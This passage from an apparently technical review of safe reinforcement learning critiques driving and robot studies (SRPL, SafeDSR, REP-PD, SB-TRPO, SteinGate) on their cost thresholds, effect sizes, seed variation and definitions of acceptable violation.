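Differences in training could also explain the reversal. Mani and colleagues had trouble training the on-policy algorithms on their driving task with OmniSafe's default settings, and shrank the trust region to stabilise training. Their plain CPO agent still rarely succeeded, so it had much more room to improve than the one in the new study, which succeeded in more than three-quarters of scenarios even on a dataset it had not trained on.

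### No stated cost threshold

Keswani and Bhattacharyya list the network sizes, training length and safety horizon among their settings, but no cost threshold. Their results therefore show which agents had a lower cost, but not which ones stayed within a threshold.

Because the threshold is unreported, it is also unclear what the experiment tested. Mani and colleagues used a threshold of 1 for driving, while OmniSafe, the library used in the new study, uses 25 in its benchmark. The average costs quoted above all lie between these values, so the agents would all have failed to meet a threshold of 1 but easily met one of 25. With a threshold of 25, the constraint would have had little influence late in training, and the study would mainly show whether steps-to-cost predictions help agents that are free to ignore cost.

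For comparison, replaying the human drivers' recorded routes gave an average cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on NuPlan, far below any of the agents' costs given here.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested each agent, without further training, on the dataset it had not trained on. Each arrow in the table points from the result without SRPL to the result with it.

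| Base algorithm | Trained on NuPlan, tested on Waymo: success | Trained on NuPlan, tested on Waymo: cost | Trained on Waymo, tested on NuPlan: success | Trained on Waymo, tested on NuPlan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 76% → 72% | 2.12 → 2.63 | 79% → 83% | 2.13 → 0.86 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 75% → 60% | 3.49 → 1.45 | 65% → 49% | 2.85 → 1.61 |
| TRPO-PID | 42% → 69% | 2.95 → 5.43 | 56% → 65% | 9.70 → 3.25 |
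| OnCRPO | 90% → 71% | 7.61 → 3.81 | 75% → 77% | 2.50 → 4.56 |
| P3O | 74% → 92% | 2.22 → 2.68 | 75% → 56% | 3.23 → 1.79 |

They conclude that agents with SRPL generalise better, but the table gives little support for this. Cost fell in six of the ten pairs and success rose in five, but both improved in only two. By their own test, success rose significantly in four pairs and fell significantly in five.

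The choice of training data seems to have mattered more consistently. On Waymo, agents trained on NuPlan earned less reward, succeeded less often and left the road more often than agents trained on Waymo. CPO, with or without SRPL, did better on NuPlan after training on Waymo than after training on NuPlan itself. Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute this to Waymo's greater variety. Its scenarios contain 85 vehicles on average, compared with 52 in NuPlan, and have longer routes and more intersections. That explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of variety.

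Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with SRPL for safety-critical use because SRPL lowered its cost on both datasets and in both transfer tests. But SRPL lowered the success rate in three of those four settings. When the Waymo-trained agents drove on NuPlan, plain PPO-Lagrangian reached its destination in 65% of scenarios and left the road in 10%. With SRPL, the figures were 49% and 4%. The share of scenarios in which the car did neither therefore rose from at most 35% to at least 47%. Since cost also fell, many of these cars probably drove too cautiously to finish the route.

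A low cost can be misleading. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a driving study that uses the same simulator, MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) also trained agents on a separate racing task, where none completed even one stage of the route. Across six groups of agents, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance travelled, with a correlation of 0.98. The cars with the lowest costs were largely those that had hardly moved.

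### Noisy sensors

The results with sensor noise are more favourable to SRPL. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random Gaussian noise to the lidar readings of Waymo-trained agents and tested them on 500 scenarios. Plain CPO's average cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 at every level tested. At low to moderate noise, the versions with SRPL also earned more reward, so hesitant driving probably doesn't fully explain their lower costs.

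To find out why, Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the steering and acceleration commands CPO gave for clean and noisy readings of 100 observations. With noise equal to 10% of the sensor range, adding SRPL reduced the variance of the commands by 80 percentage points. At 1% noise, the reduction was only 3.5 points. They infer that the predictions act as a stabilising signal.

This shows that the commands became steadier, but not that the predictions caused this. The steps-to-cost model presumably receives the same noisy readings, so its output could also be wrong. An agent that had learned to react less to its sensors would produce steady commands too. Testing the policy with predictions calculated from clean readings, or with a constant in their place, would help separate these explanations. Real sensor faults, such as those caused by rain or glare, may affect neighbouring readings together,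 which independent random noise would not reproduce.

### Effect sizes that leave out the ties

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested each difference with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two agents scenario by scenario. They define the effect size as $r = |z|/\sqrt{n}$, where $z$ is the test statistic and $n$ is the number of scenarios. They consider an effect size of at least 0.5 large, and their significant improvements have effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.86.

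Those values are too high for $n = 1{,}000$. In any one scenario, a car either succeeds or fails. Let $b$ be the number of scenarios in which only the agent with SRPL succeeded, and $c$ the number in which only the agent without it did. The scenarios in which both succeeded or both failed are ties and contribute nothing to the statistic, which becomes

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} .$$

In one pair, success rose from 0.81 to 0.90, so $b - c = 90$. The effect size is largest if SRPL never turned a success into a failure, which gives $b = 90$ and $c = 0$. Then $z = \sqrt{90} \approx 9.5$ and $r = 9.5/\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.30$, but the reported value is 0.85.

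That value is possible only if $n$ counts just the scenarios in which the outcomes differed. The formula then simplifies to $(b-c)/(b+c)$, which equals 0.85 if SRPL gained about 98 scenarios and lost about 8. In the other 894, it made no difference to success.

CPO's transfer from Waymo to NuPlan is an even clearer example. Success rose by only four percentage points, from 79% to 83%, but the reported effect size is 0.84. With all 1,000 scenarios included, it could be at most 0.20, which is small on the scale that Keswani and Bhattacharyya use. Their effect sizes measure how consistently SRPL helped when it changed the outcome, not how often it changed the outcome.

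### Variation between training runs

The differences between the tested agents are just as significant despite the error in the effect sizes. If one agent gains 98 scenarios and loses 8, it is almost certainly better than the other on traffic of this kind. But a designer who wants to use SRPL will train a new agent, and whether SRPL would help again depends on how much results vary between training runs.

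Testing on more scenarios cannot answer this question. With 1,000 scenarios, two agents trained the same way could differ significantly just because one had a luckier random seed. The spreads in the transfer results are also calculated across scenarios, so they do not show how much results varied across the four seeds.

Tetteh and Fleming measured this kind of variation by accident. They repeated a set of MetaDrive runs to test a new setting, then found that the setting had never taken effect, so the two sets had identical configurations. The share of episodes with a cost above four times the threshold differed between the sets by 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels. On the hardest level, it differed by 11.5 points even when they compared only the four seeds the sets shared.

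The rise in success from 0.81 to 0.90 is therefore about as large as the difference retraining alone can produce. The comparison is rough because Tetteh and Fleming measured high-cost episodes instead of successes and trained for only a million steps.

Even a better test would have little statistical power with four seeds per version. If the eight runs in a pair are ranked by success, an exact two-sided test reaches $p = 0.03$ only when all four runs with SRPL beat all four without it. Any overlap gives a value above 0.05. Adding seeds would take a lot of compute, since the study already needed 80 runs of 12 to 20 hours each. Publishing the success rate and cost of every run would require no new training and would show whether the results were consistent across seeds.

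### Does the benefit depend on the base algorithm?

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that SRPL's usefulness depends on the base algorithm and the dataset. This is plausible, because the five algorithms respond to cost differently.

However, their results do not establish a stable pattern for each algorithm. P3O improved on both measures on both datasets, but in each transfer test it improved on one measure and got worse on the other. SRPL raised TRPO-PID's cost in three of the four settings and cut it by two-thirds in the fourth. The clearest pattern is that PPO-Lagrangian's cost fell in all four settings. But with five algorithms and two measures, chance alone would produce about one such streak, and the settings are not independent because the transfer tests reuse the same trained agents.

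Tetteh and Fleming's main experiment shows that an added signal can have opposite effects on the same base algorithm. They gave PPO-Lagrangian a reward bonus based on how well each camera frame matched descriptions of good driving, as scored by CLIP, an image-recognition model. On the hardest MetaDrive level, the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the threshold fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, with ten seeds per version. On the easiest level, it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, with only three seeds per version. The policy never received CLIP's scores as an input, so the experiment did not test a representation module.

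They also found that the base algorithm's settings can determine which method does better. On the racing task, their method had a high-cost rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for a PPO-Lagrangian baseline with matching settings and 18.3% for one with a different update schedule and starting multiplier. Different settings may also explain why Mani and colleagues got different results for CPO than Keswani and Bhattacharyya did.

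No other independent study appears to have tested a representation module across several base algorithms. A more decisive study would use a stated cost threshold, tune each base algorithm before adding the module, and train each version with at least ten random seeds. It would also include a control missing from both studies of SRPL, a module of the same size that predicts something unrelated to safety.

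## Representations built into the learner

FCSRL and SRPL give extra inputs to a base algorithm that could run without them. Other methods build the whole learner around a representation, which determines how the agent explores, estimates cost or chooses actions. Researchers can prove guarantees for such a learner as a whole, and one design lets them change the cost function without retraining everything. But the representation is harder to test separately or reuse with another algorithm.

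### Low-rank transitions

The theorems for linear problems assume that the designer supplies numerical features for every state and action. In a low-rank problem, suitable features exist but the agent has to discover them. The transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a),\, \mu(s') \rangle,$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ and $\mu(s')$ are vectors of $d$ numbers, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

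Suppose an action makes a robot drift left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, so $\phi = (0.7, 0.3)$. If the robot ends up on a certain square in 20% of left drifts and 50% of right drifts, then $\mu = (0.2, 0.5)$ for that square. The probability of reaching it is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.29$. With 1,000 states and four actions, a full transition table has 4 million entries, while the vectors $\phi$ and $\mu$ with $d = 10$ have only 50,000 in total.

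This structure suits a problem with both reward and cost. For any function $V$ of the next state, the expected value is

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \Bigl\langle \phi(s,a),\; \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,V(s') \Bigr\rangle .$$

The second vector does not depend on the current state or action, so the same features can predict both future reward and future cost, with different weights for each.

### Learning features and policy together

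Zhou and colleagues state the constraint as a safety score that must stay at or above a threshold, which is a cost limit with the sign reversed. Their method, REP-PD-TEG, repeats five steps:

1. The agent starts from a state typical of its previous policy and takes three actions. Each is random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows that policy.
2. From a list of candidate pairs of $\phi$ and $\mu$, the algorithm picks the pair that makes all the recorded transitions most likely.
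3. It calculates an uncertainty bonus for every state and action, which is large where the data contain few similar features.
4. It plans with the learned transition model, choosing the policy with the highest reward plus multiplier times safety score. It adds the bonus to both.
5. It updates the multiplier using the estimated safety score.

The bonus is $\alpha\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$, up to a cap, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over recorded transitions plus a small constant term. If each feature marked one kind of situation, the bonus for a situation would be about $0.1\alpha$ after 100 visits and $0.01\alpha$ after 10,000.

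Adding the bonus to the safety score makes unfamiliar situations look safer than they do from the data alone. This draws the agent towards situations where it needs data, and under soft violation, later safe episodes can offset the harm. DOPE+ instead plans with pessimistic cost estimates.

A second version, REP-PD-H-TEG, adds a pessimistic check to control hard violation. It subtracts the bonus and an allowance for model error from the safety score, then raises the multiplier in small steps until a candidate policy meets the threshold with this reduced score. If no candidate passes before the multiplier reaches $K^{1/4}$, where $K$ is the number of rounds, the algorithm uses the last candidate.

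### The returned policy and the exploring policy

In each round, the algorithm plans a policy, called the returned policy, and mixes it with random actions to form the exploring policy. Zhou and colleagues shrink the share of random actions in round $k$ as $k^{-p}$. Less exploration gives poorer features, so the returned policy's regret and soft violation grow as $K^{1/2+p}$. Random actions add $K^{1-p}$ to the exploring policy's totals. The two terms grow at the same rate when $p = 1/4$.

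The table gives the best choice of $p$ for each case, with only the dependence on $K$.

| Violation | Policy scored | $p$ | Regret | Violation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Returned | 0 | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ |
| Soft | Exploring | 1/4 | $K^{3/4}$ | $K^{3/4}$ |
| Hard | Returned | 0 | $K^{3/4}$ | $K^{1/2}$ |
| Hard | Exploring | 1/8 | $K^{7/8}$ | $K^{7/8}$ |

When $K$ is one million rounds, $K^{7/8}$ is about 178 times as large as $K^{1/2}$. The returned policy has its best rates at $p = 0$, where the learner always chooses all three actions in step 1 at random. The strongest guarantee therefore comes with the least cautious exploration, which would be a poor trade-off on a physical robot.

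Even the bounds for the exploring policy leave out some harm. To reach a typical state, a real agent would have to run from the start for a random number of steps, about 100 on average if $\gamma = 0.99$, and the bounds do not count any harm during these runs. They also treat the exploring policy as a fixed mixture, and do not cover the three-action sequence the agent carries out.

Zhou and colleagues scale the safety score so that violation cannot exceed 1 per round. With four actions, ten features and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\sqrt{K}$ is about 4 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The soft-violation bound is therefore uninformative for the first $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ rounds, because it is larger than the maximum possible total violation.

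The proofs also assume that the list of candidate features is finite and contains the true ones, and that the algorithm searches the list and plans without error. The bound depends on the logarithm of the list's length, so the length matters little. Including the exact true features is harder, since there may be no setting of a neural network that matches a robot's dynamics perfectly. The proofs also require a sampling oracle that supplies the typical states, and Slater's condition must hold. For the hard-violation result, the best action in every state must also be better than every other action by at least a fixed amount.

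### Earlier and later proofs

*Double Duality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already proved bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$ on regret and soft violation for low-rank problems with unknown features when Zhou and colleagues presented their guarantees as the first for learning a representation in low-rank constrained problems with continuous states. Both algorithms use maximum likelihood and random probing actions, but the earlier one then searches all the transition models consistent with the data for the most favourable combination of model and policy. This search is NP-hard in general, so Li, Liu and colleagues assume an oracle that performs it. Zhou and colleagues replace the search with a bonus, and their main additions are the bounds on hard violation and on the exploring policy.

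A month later, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, made a similar claim to be first. Their method, MFRLC, looks for the function of the next state that the current features predict worst, then adjusts the features to predict it better. When exploratory actions are excluded, its regret and soft violation both grow as $K^{3/4}$. This is worse than the $\sqrt{K}$ rate of Zhou and colleagues, but MFRLC does not need to learn $\mu$ or otherwise model the transitions.

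Liu and colleagues tested a neural version on a task they designed. The agent sees noisy images and must choose "forward" at every step to earn a reward of 1. A "hazard" action incurs a cost of 1 and sends the agent backwards or ends in failure. With six steps, MFRLC was the only method to approach the full reward within the cost threshold of 1. With eight steps, it averaged a reward of 0.69 over five seeds, compared with 0.51 for BRIEE, an existing representation-learning method to which they had added a multiplier. MFRLC's cumulative violation was also lower, at 207 compared with 683. With twelve steps, its reward fell to 0.02.

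This task mainly tests exploration. The rewarding action incurs no cost and the costly one never helps, so an agent that found the best policy would stay within the cost threshold even if it ignored cost. A random agent would find the right sequence once in 729 episodes with six steps, but only once in about 531,000 with twelve, which probably explains the failure. The theorem does not cover the neural version, which also predicts the next state by a contrastive method, with a slowly changing target encoder like FCSRL's.

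### A paired test with negative returns

Zhou and colleagues first ran REP-PD-TEG on a ten-state job-scheduling problem. It had higher regret than an unconstrained method with similar features but violated the constraint much less. They draw no statistical conclusion from this single run.

REP-PD-NN, a neural version for Safety Gym, is built on SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. It learns its features from small batches of data instead of by exact maximum likelihood, and it has no uncertainty bonus. The baseline is trained the same way but uses raw states and actions instead of the learned features. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds after a million steps.

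| Task | Return, raw input | Return, learned features | Cost, raw input | Cost, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | −1.38 ± 0.58 | −0.14 ± 0.03 | 27.85 ± 18.99 | 16.45 ± 12.69 |
| PointPush1 | −1.40 ± 0.60 | −0.17 ± 0.12 | 32.17 ± 14.66 | 12.13 ± 6.95 |
| PointPush2 | −1.40 ± 0.71 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | 13.00 ± 8.17 | 10.90 ± 3.85 |

Return and cost both improved on all three tasks. On PointGoal1, the gain in return is about 3.7 times its standard error, but the reduction in cost is smaller than its standard error. PointPush1 is the only task where the cost reduction is about twice its standard error.

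Every return is still negative. These tasks reward progress towards a goal, so a robot that stood still would earn about 0, probably at little or no cost, and would beat both versions on both measures. By contrast, Mani and colleagues' plain CPO agent earned 6.25 on PointGoal1. The learned features improved an agent that was still failing, which is weak evidence about whether they would help one that can do the task.

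Zhou and colleagues describe the table as the "completed positive results" and say that they excluded failed or preliminary runs. If they chose these three tasks because the features helped, improvement on all three is no evidence that the features usually help. They also do not give the cost threshold for these runs, so the table does not show whether an average cost of 16.45 was within it.

### SafeDSR: separating movement from cost

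An ordinary cost critic combines where the agent is likely to go and how much each place costs into a single estimate. If the hazards move, that estimate is wrong even though the agent still moves the same way. SafeDSR, by Girstl and colleagues, learns the two parts separately.

A successor representation records how often the agent can expect to visit each state after taking an action. Suppose going left leads to three steps on square A and one on square B, while going right leads to one step on A and five on B. If only A is hazardous, going left costs 3 and going right costs 1. If the hazard moves to B, going left costs 1 and going right costs 5. The visit counts have not changed, so the agent can update its choice immediately.

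In a continuous environment, SafeDSR replaces the counts with successor features,

$$M(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Bigr],$$

where $\phi$ is a learned vector of 128 numbers. It approximates the immediate reward as $\phi \cdot w_R$ and the immediate cost as $\phi \cdot w_C$. The expected future reward and cost are then $Q_R = M \cdot w_R$ and $Q_C = M \cdot w_C$, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$. In principle, a new cost function requires only new weights $w_C$. A change in the multiplier requires no retraining of the value estimates, because $\lambda$ enters only when the agent chooses an action.

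However, $M$ describes the policy the agent has been following. After a hazard moves, the new weights show the cost of each next action if the agent then carried on as before, but not the benefit of a detour that the old policy would never have taken. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method that draws on policies learned for several previous tasks, which gives the agent more alternatives to compare. In simulation, the method visited unsafe states less often than competing methods.

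### SafeDSR in one, two and three rooms

Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in a simple maze with continuous positions. The agent moves up, down, left or right by about 0.75 of a cell. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. Each step in a hazardous cell adds 1 to the cost, which has a budget of 5 per episode. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

SafeDSR was compared with 11 OmniSafe algorithms and with SafeDQN, which uses the same multiplier rule and exploration schedule but an ordinary value network. The table shows how many training episodes reached the goal within the cost budget over 500,000 steps. Each count is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results from ten seeds.

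| Rooms | SafeDSR | SafeDQN | Best OmniSafe algorithm | SafeDSR final cost, middle half | SafeDSR final cost, all seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,792 | 8,164 | 6,899 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 2,138 | 98 | 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 682 | 0 | 0 | 5.8 | 26.0 |

SafeDSR was unremarkable in the one-room maze but far ahead in the mazes with two or three rooms. When the two-room maze had no hazards, most of the OmniSafe algorithms reached the goal more often than SafeDSR, so the extra rooms alone do not explain the difference. Girstl and colleagues suspect exploration was the main problem. SafeDSR and SafeDQN still took a random action a quarter of the time late in training, which helped them find a way around the hazards, while many of the other agents got stuck in corners.

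The comparison with SafeDQN is therefore the most useful one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of successor features. SafeDSR makes ten network updates at each training step, while SafeDQN apparently makes one, with half the batch size. SafeDQN also did much better in the two-room maze when it trained for longer. Successor features may have sped up learning, but some of the gap could come from SafeDSR's extra computation.

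The last two columns also undercut the claim that SafeDSR stayed within budget in the mazes with several rooms. With three rooms, its final cost was above 5 even for the middle half of seeds, and the average over all ten seeds was five times the budget. An interquartile mean summarizes safety poorly because it discards the worst quarter of the runs.

### Moving the hazards

To test adaptation, Girstl and colleagues trained SafeDSR around a diamond-shaped hazard and then changed the hazard. In one test, they replaced the diamond with a large square that left less safe space. In the other, they swapped the safe and hazardous areas, except for small connections to the start and goal. They first retrained only the reward and cost weights, then adjusted the multiplier, and finally trained the whole model for 100,000 more updates.

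In the test with the square, the plotted paths moved away from the new hazard after only the weights had changed. The agent also found usable paths when the safe and hazardous areas swapped places. These results support the main idea, but the tests compare versions of SafeDSR only with each other. They do not show how much faster it adapts than a standard algorithm.

To adapt, an agent needs features for the places that become important. An agent that has learned to avoid an area collects little data there, and SafeDSR stops updating its features after 50,000 steps. Training the feature network beforehand on random positions from the maze generally improved the results. Without this pretraining, retraining the whole model sometimes made the agent worse. The method also requires rewards and costs to be linear in the features, which is harder to achieve in complex environments. The current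 version handles only a small set of discrete actions.

### Contrastive learning for exploration

Doan and colleagues use a representation to decide when to restrict exploration. Their method builds on an earlier "domain priors" method that learns from related tasks which actions are usually bad. The earlier method rejects any action whose estimated value is below the average for the current state. Unless all the values are equal, some action falls below the average, so the agent loses options even in states where no action is dangerous.

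Doan and colleagues add a check on the state. They train an encoder to compress each image into 50 numbers, with a contrastive loss for every pair of states:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} D^2 & \text{if both states are safe or both are unsafe,} \\ \max(0,\; 10 - D^2) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the distance between their encodings. The loss pulls states of the same kind together and pushes a safe and an unsafe state at least $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ apart. A second loss trains the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the image.

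The agent stores up to 100 encodings of unsafe states it has visited and compares its current state with ten of them. If the average distance is below 2.5, it applies the action check with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it explores freely.

The tests used three small grid mazes with one to three strips of lava. Stepping into lava ended the episode, and only reaching the goal earned a reward. Over 200,000 steps and three seeds, the domain-priors agent stayed near the start and earned nothing. The new method had the highest return in two of the three mazes, but its returns varied widely between seeds in the two harder ones. It entered lava more often than the domain-priors agent, but much less often than agents with no safety check.

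These results show that blocking actions everywhere can stop an agent from learning, and that checking the state can prevent this. They are weaker evidence of transfer, because two of the three test mazes were among the four tasks used to learn which actions are bad. The method also has no cost threshold, so a designer cannot set a particular level of safety.

### What the learner gains and what it loses in portability

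A built-in representation can affect decisions that an extra input cannot control directly. It can send the agent to collect data where its features are uncertain, or turn off a safety check where none is needed. SafeDSR can also reuse what it has learned when the definition of harm changes. FCSRL and SRPL train on labels derived from the cost signal, so a new cost function makes those labels outdated.

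SafeDSR works only with learners whose value estimates are linear in its features and that can compare every available action. SRPL is less restrictive and can be added to CPO or SautéRL with few changes. Girstl and colleagues suggest adapting SafeDSR to learners such as TD3 and SAC, which would require a separate policy network for continuous controls.

Representations built into the learner are also harder to test, because removing them changes the algorithm. SafeDSR without its successor features is a different algorithm, so even SafeDQN is only an approximate control. Zhou and colleagues obtained a paired comparison, but to do so they dropped the bonus and exact planning that their theorems rely on. The resulting algorithm, REP-PD-NN, is close to an ordinary Lagrangian learner with a representation module, so its results cannot confirm the theory.

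For a robot with continuous controls, add-on modules currently have stronger experimental support, because researchers have tested them on agents that can do the task. SafeDSR is more promising when a robot has a few discrete actions and the hazards move often, as in a warehouse whose layout changes every week.

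## What counts as an acceptable violation

Nearly every result so far is based on an agent's average cost, but two agents with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose policy A has a cost of 24 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 88% of episodes and 200 in the other 12%. Both average 24 and so meet a limit of 25, even though B's cost is eight times the limit in 12% of its episodes.

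### Five readings of a threshold

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode, $c_t$ the cost of step $t$ and $d$ the threshold. The table lists five conditions that a designer might mean by "staying under the threshold" and shows how each policy scores, assuming that every unsafe step costs 1.

| Reading | Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | 24 | 24 |
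| Chance of exceeding the limit | $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$ | 0% | 12% |
| Average over the worst 10% of episodes | $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le d$ | 24 | 200 |
| Peak cost of a single step | $\max_t c_t \le b$ | 1 in every episode | 1 in 12% of episodes, otherwise 0 |
| No cost at all | $\Pr(C > 0) = 0$ | 100% of episodes fail | 12% of episodes fail |

Which policy is safer depends on the reading. A is better at avoiding occasional disasters, while B is better at limiting how often anything goes wrong. Both fail the last and strictest condition, but B comes closer to meeting it.

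*Safety by Design* (2026) uses the second reading for problems with one decision per round. The designer specifies $\delta$, the tolerated probability that the realised cost exceeds the limit. The size of the excess does not matter under this reading, so policy B would still score 12% if its bad episodes cost 2,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size into account by averaging over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes:

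$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Bigl\{ z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, C - z)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes as a possible replacement for expected cost that accounts for rare, extreme outcomes. The result depends on $\alpha$. B's worst tenth of episodes averages 200, but its worst quarter averages only 96 because it includes harmless episodes. At $\alpha = 1$, the measure is the ordinary average. If the worst tenth averages at most 25, the overall average is also at most 25, and no more than 10% of episodes can exceed 25.

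A policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives each step its own limit, based partly on the remaining budget and the number of steps left.

### How a peak-cost limit can become an average

In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) argue for limiting peak cost because one large violation can be catastrophic even when the total cost is small. Their strict condition covers every state the policy can reach. This condition is hard to evaluate, so they limit the expected peak instead, which reintroduces averaging.

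An example from the paper shows the difference between a strict limit on peak cost and a limit on the average peak across episodes. An agent can stop, which earns 4 at no cost and ends the episode, or continue, which earns 8 at a cost of 0.5 and leaves it facing the same choice. The limit is 0.4. The strict limit would rule out continuing, but the averaged one lets the agent continue at the first step with probability 0.8, so the peak exceeds 0.4 in 80% of episodes.

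Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use this example to prove that strong duality can fail for peak cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best permitted policy that repeats the same random choice at every step earns 25.7, while the Lagrangian bound is 64.8. (The published proof uses a multiplier of −152, but the result holds with the sign corrected.)

The gap disappears if the agent can remember what it has done. Once it has continued, the peak is already 0.5, and continuing again cannot raise it. The agent should therefore randomize only its first choice, continuing with probability 0.8, and then keep going if it continued. Always continuing earns 80, so this policy earns $0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 4 = 64.8$ with an expected peak of exactly 0.4. Average-cost problems don't require this memory, because some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

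### Violations in training and after it

A designer also has to specify which period the threshold covers. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy that the agent runs while learning to have an expected cost within the limit. It guarantees this with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where $\delta$ concerns the chance that learning goes wrong, not the chance of a bad episode. If $2\delta$ is 1%, a designer can be 99% sure that every policy averages at most 25, but every one of them could still be policy B. Policy B also has no hard violation, because hard violations depend only on each policy's expected cost.

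Wagner and colleagues take the opposite approach with SB-TRPO. They judge only the trained policy, and assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting where violations do no harm. This assumption is reasonable for a car that learns in a simulator, but not for a robot that learns on a factory floor.

### SB-TRPO: aiming for no cost

SB-TRPO uses the strictest reading, in which the probability of ever incurring a cost must be zero. Because costs are never negative, this is the same as requiring an average cost of zero, the only threshold at which the strict and average readings are equivalent. Wagner and colleagues can therefore use standard constrained methods to pursue zero cost.

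Each update must achieve 75% of the largest available cost reduction. It does this by blending two steps within the trust region, the best one for reward and the best one for cost. Suppose the cost step would lower the predicted cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. The update must then lower the cost by 1.5, so it is five-sixths cost step and one-sixth reward step. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the exact version of this update converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost.

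Wagner and colleagues report the safety probability (the share of episodes with no cost) and the safe reward (the average return with every unsafe episode counted as 0). They trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds. On a task where a car-like robot drives in circles, SB-TRPO had a safety probability of 99% and a safe reward of 7.5, compared with 81% and 11 for TRPO-Lagrangian. SB-TRPO was therefore safer, but its safe reward was about a third lower.

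No method came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks. On the harder Goal task with the Point robot, SB-TRPO kept 68% of episodes free of cost and had an average cost of 18, so the other 32% must have averaged about 56. Although the agent was trained to avoid all cost, it ended up resembling policy B, and it would still meet a limit of 25 on average cost. CUP, one of the ten existing methods tested against SB-TRPO, earned three times as much reward on this task, 7.2 against 2.4, but its average cost was 110.

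Wagner and colleagues also reran some of the baselines with a limit of 15. The table shows the results for CPO.

| Task | CPO, limit 0: safe reward (safety probability) | CPO, limit 15: safe reward (safety probability) | SB-TRPO: safe reward (safety probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 (99%) | 8.3 (54%) | 7.5 (99%) |
| Point Push | −1.2 (77%) | 0.24 (61%) | 0.33 (79%) |
| Point Goal | −1.3 (86%) | 0.29 (69%) | 1.6 (68%) |
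| Swimmer speed limit | −3.8 (99%) | 0.00 (0.1%) | 48 (98%) |

They conclude that a looser limit reduces safety without a matching gain in reward. That is too strong for CPO on the circle task, where the safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 even though nearly half of the episodes were unsafe and so counted as 0. The swimmer results support their conclusion better. With a limit of 15, almost every episode included some speeding, because an agent that maximises reward will use whatever cost it is allowed. Safe reward was near zero there because unsafe episodes count as 0 however much reward they earn, so it doesn't show that the robot stopped swimming.

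### SteinGate: watching the distribution of costs

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the whole distribution of episode costs to CPO. The method divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. It then compares recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. The reference specifies how many episodes should have no cost, how many may reach the limit, and how the rest should be spread between 0 and 1.

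The check computes

$$U = \text{risk under the reference} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the reference}.$$

The distance increases if too many episodes reach the limit or too few have no cost. For episodes in between, it uses the kernelised Stein discrepancy, which measures how poorly a sample fits a known distribution without estimating the sample's own distribution. If $U$ is at most 0.10, the next update improves reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost. $\lambda$ makes the check stricter or looser and does not weigh cost against reward.

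Each method trained for 10 million steps with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit over the last fifth of training and, in brackets, the average return of those episodes. EVO is an earlier method that fits a statistical model to the most extreme costs.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.8% (19.2) | 98.8% (3.7) | 98.7% (9.8) |
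| Car Goal | 25.7% (22.9) | 99.7% (3.2) | 99.8% (12.7) |
| Point Circle | 77.5% (47.2) | 99.0% (44.3) | 99.2% (46.2) |
| Car Circle | 57.8% (18.2) | 99.5% (15.6) | 99.7% (16.8) |

SteinGate earned 45% to 49% less return than CPO's compliant episodes on the Goal tasks, but only 2% to 8% less on the circle tasks. It matched EVO's compliance and earned more reward on all four tasks. EVO may have been at a disadvantage because Chemingui and colleagues had to choose several of its undocumented settings after limited tests.

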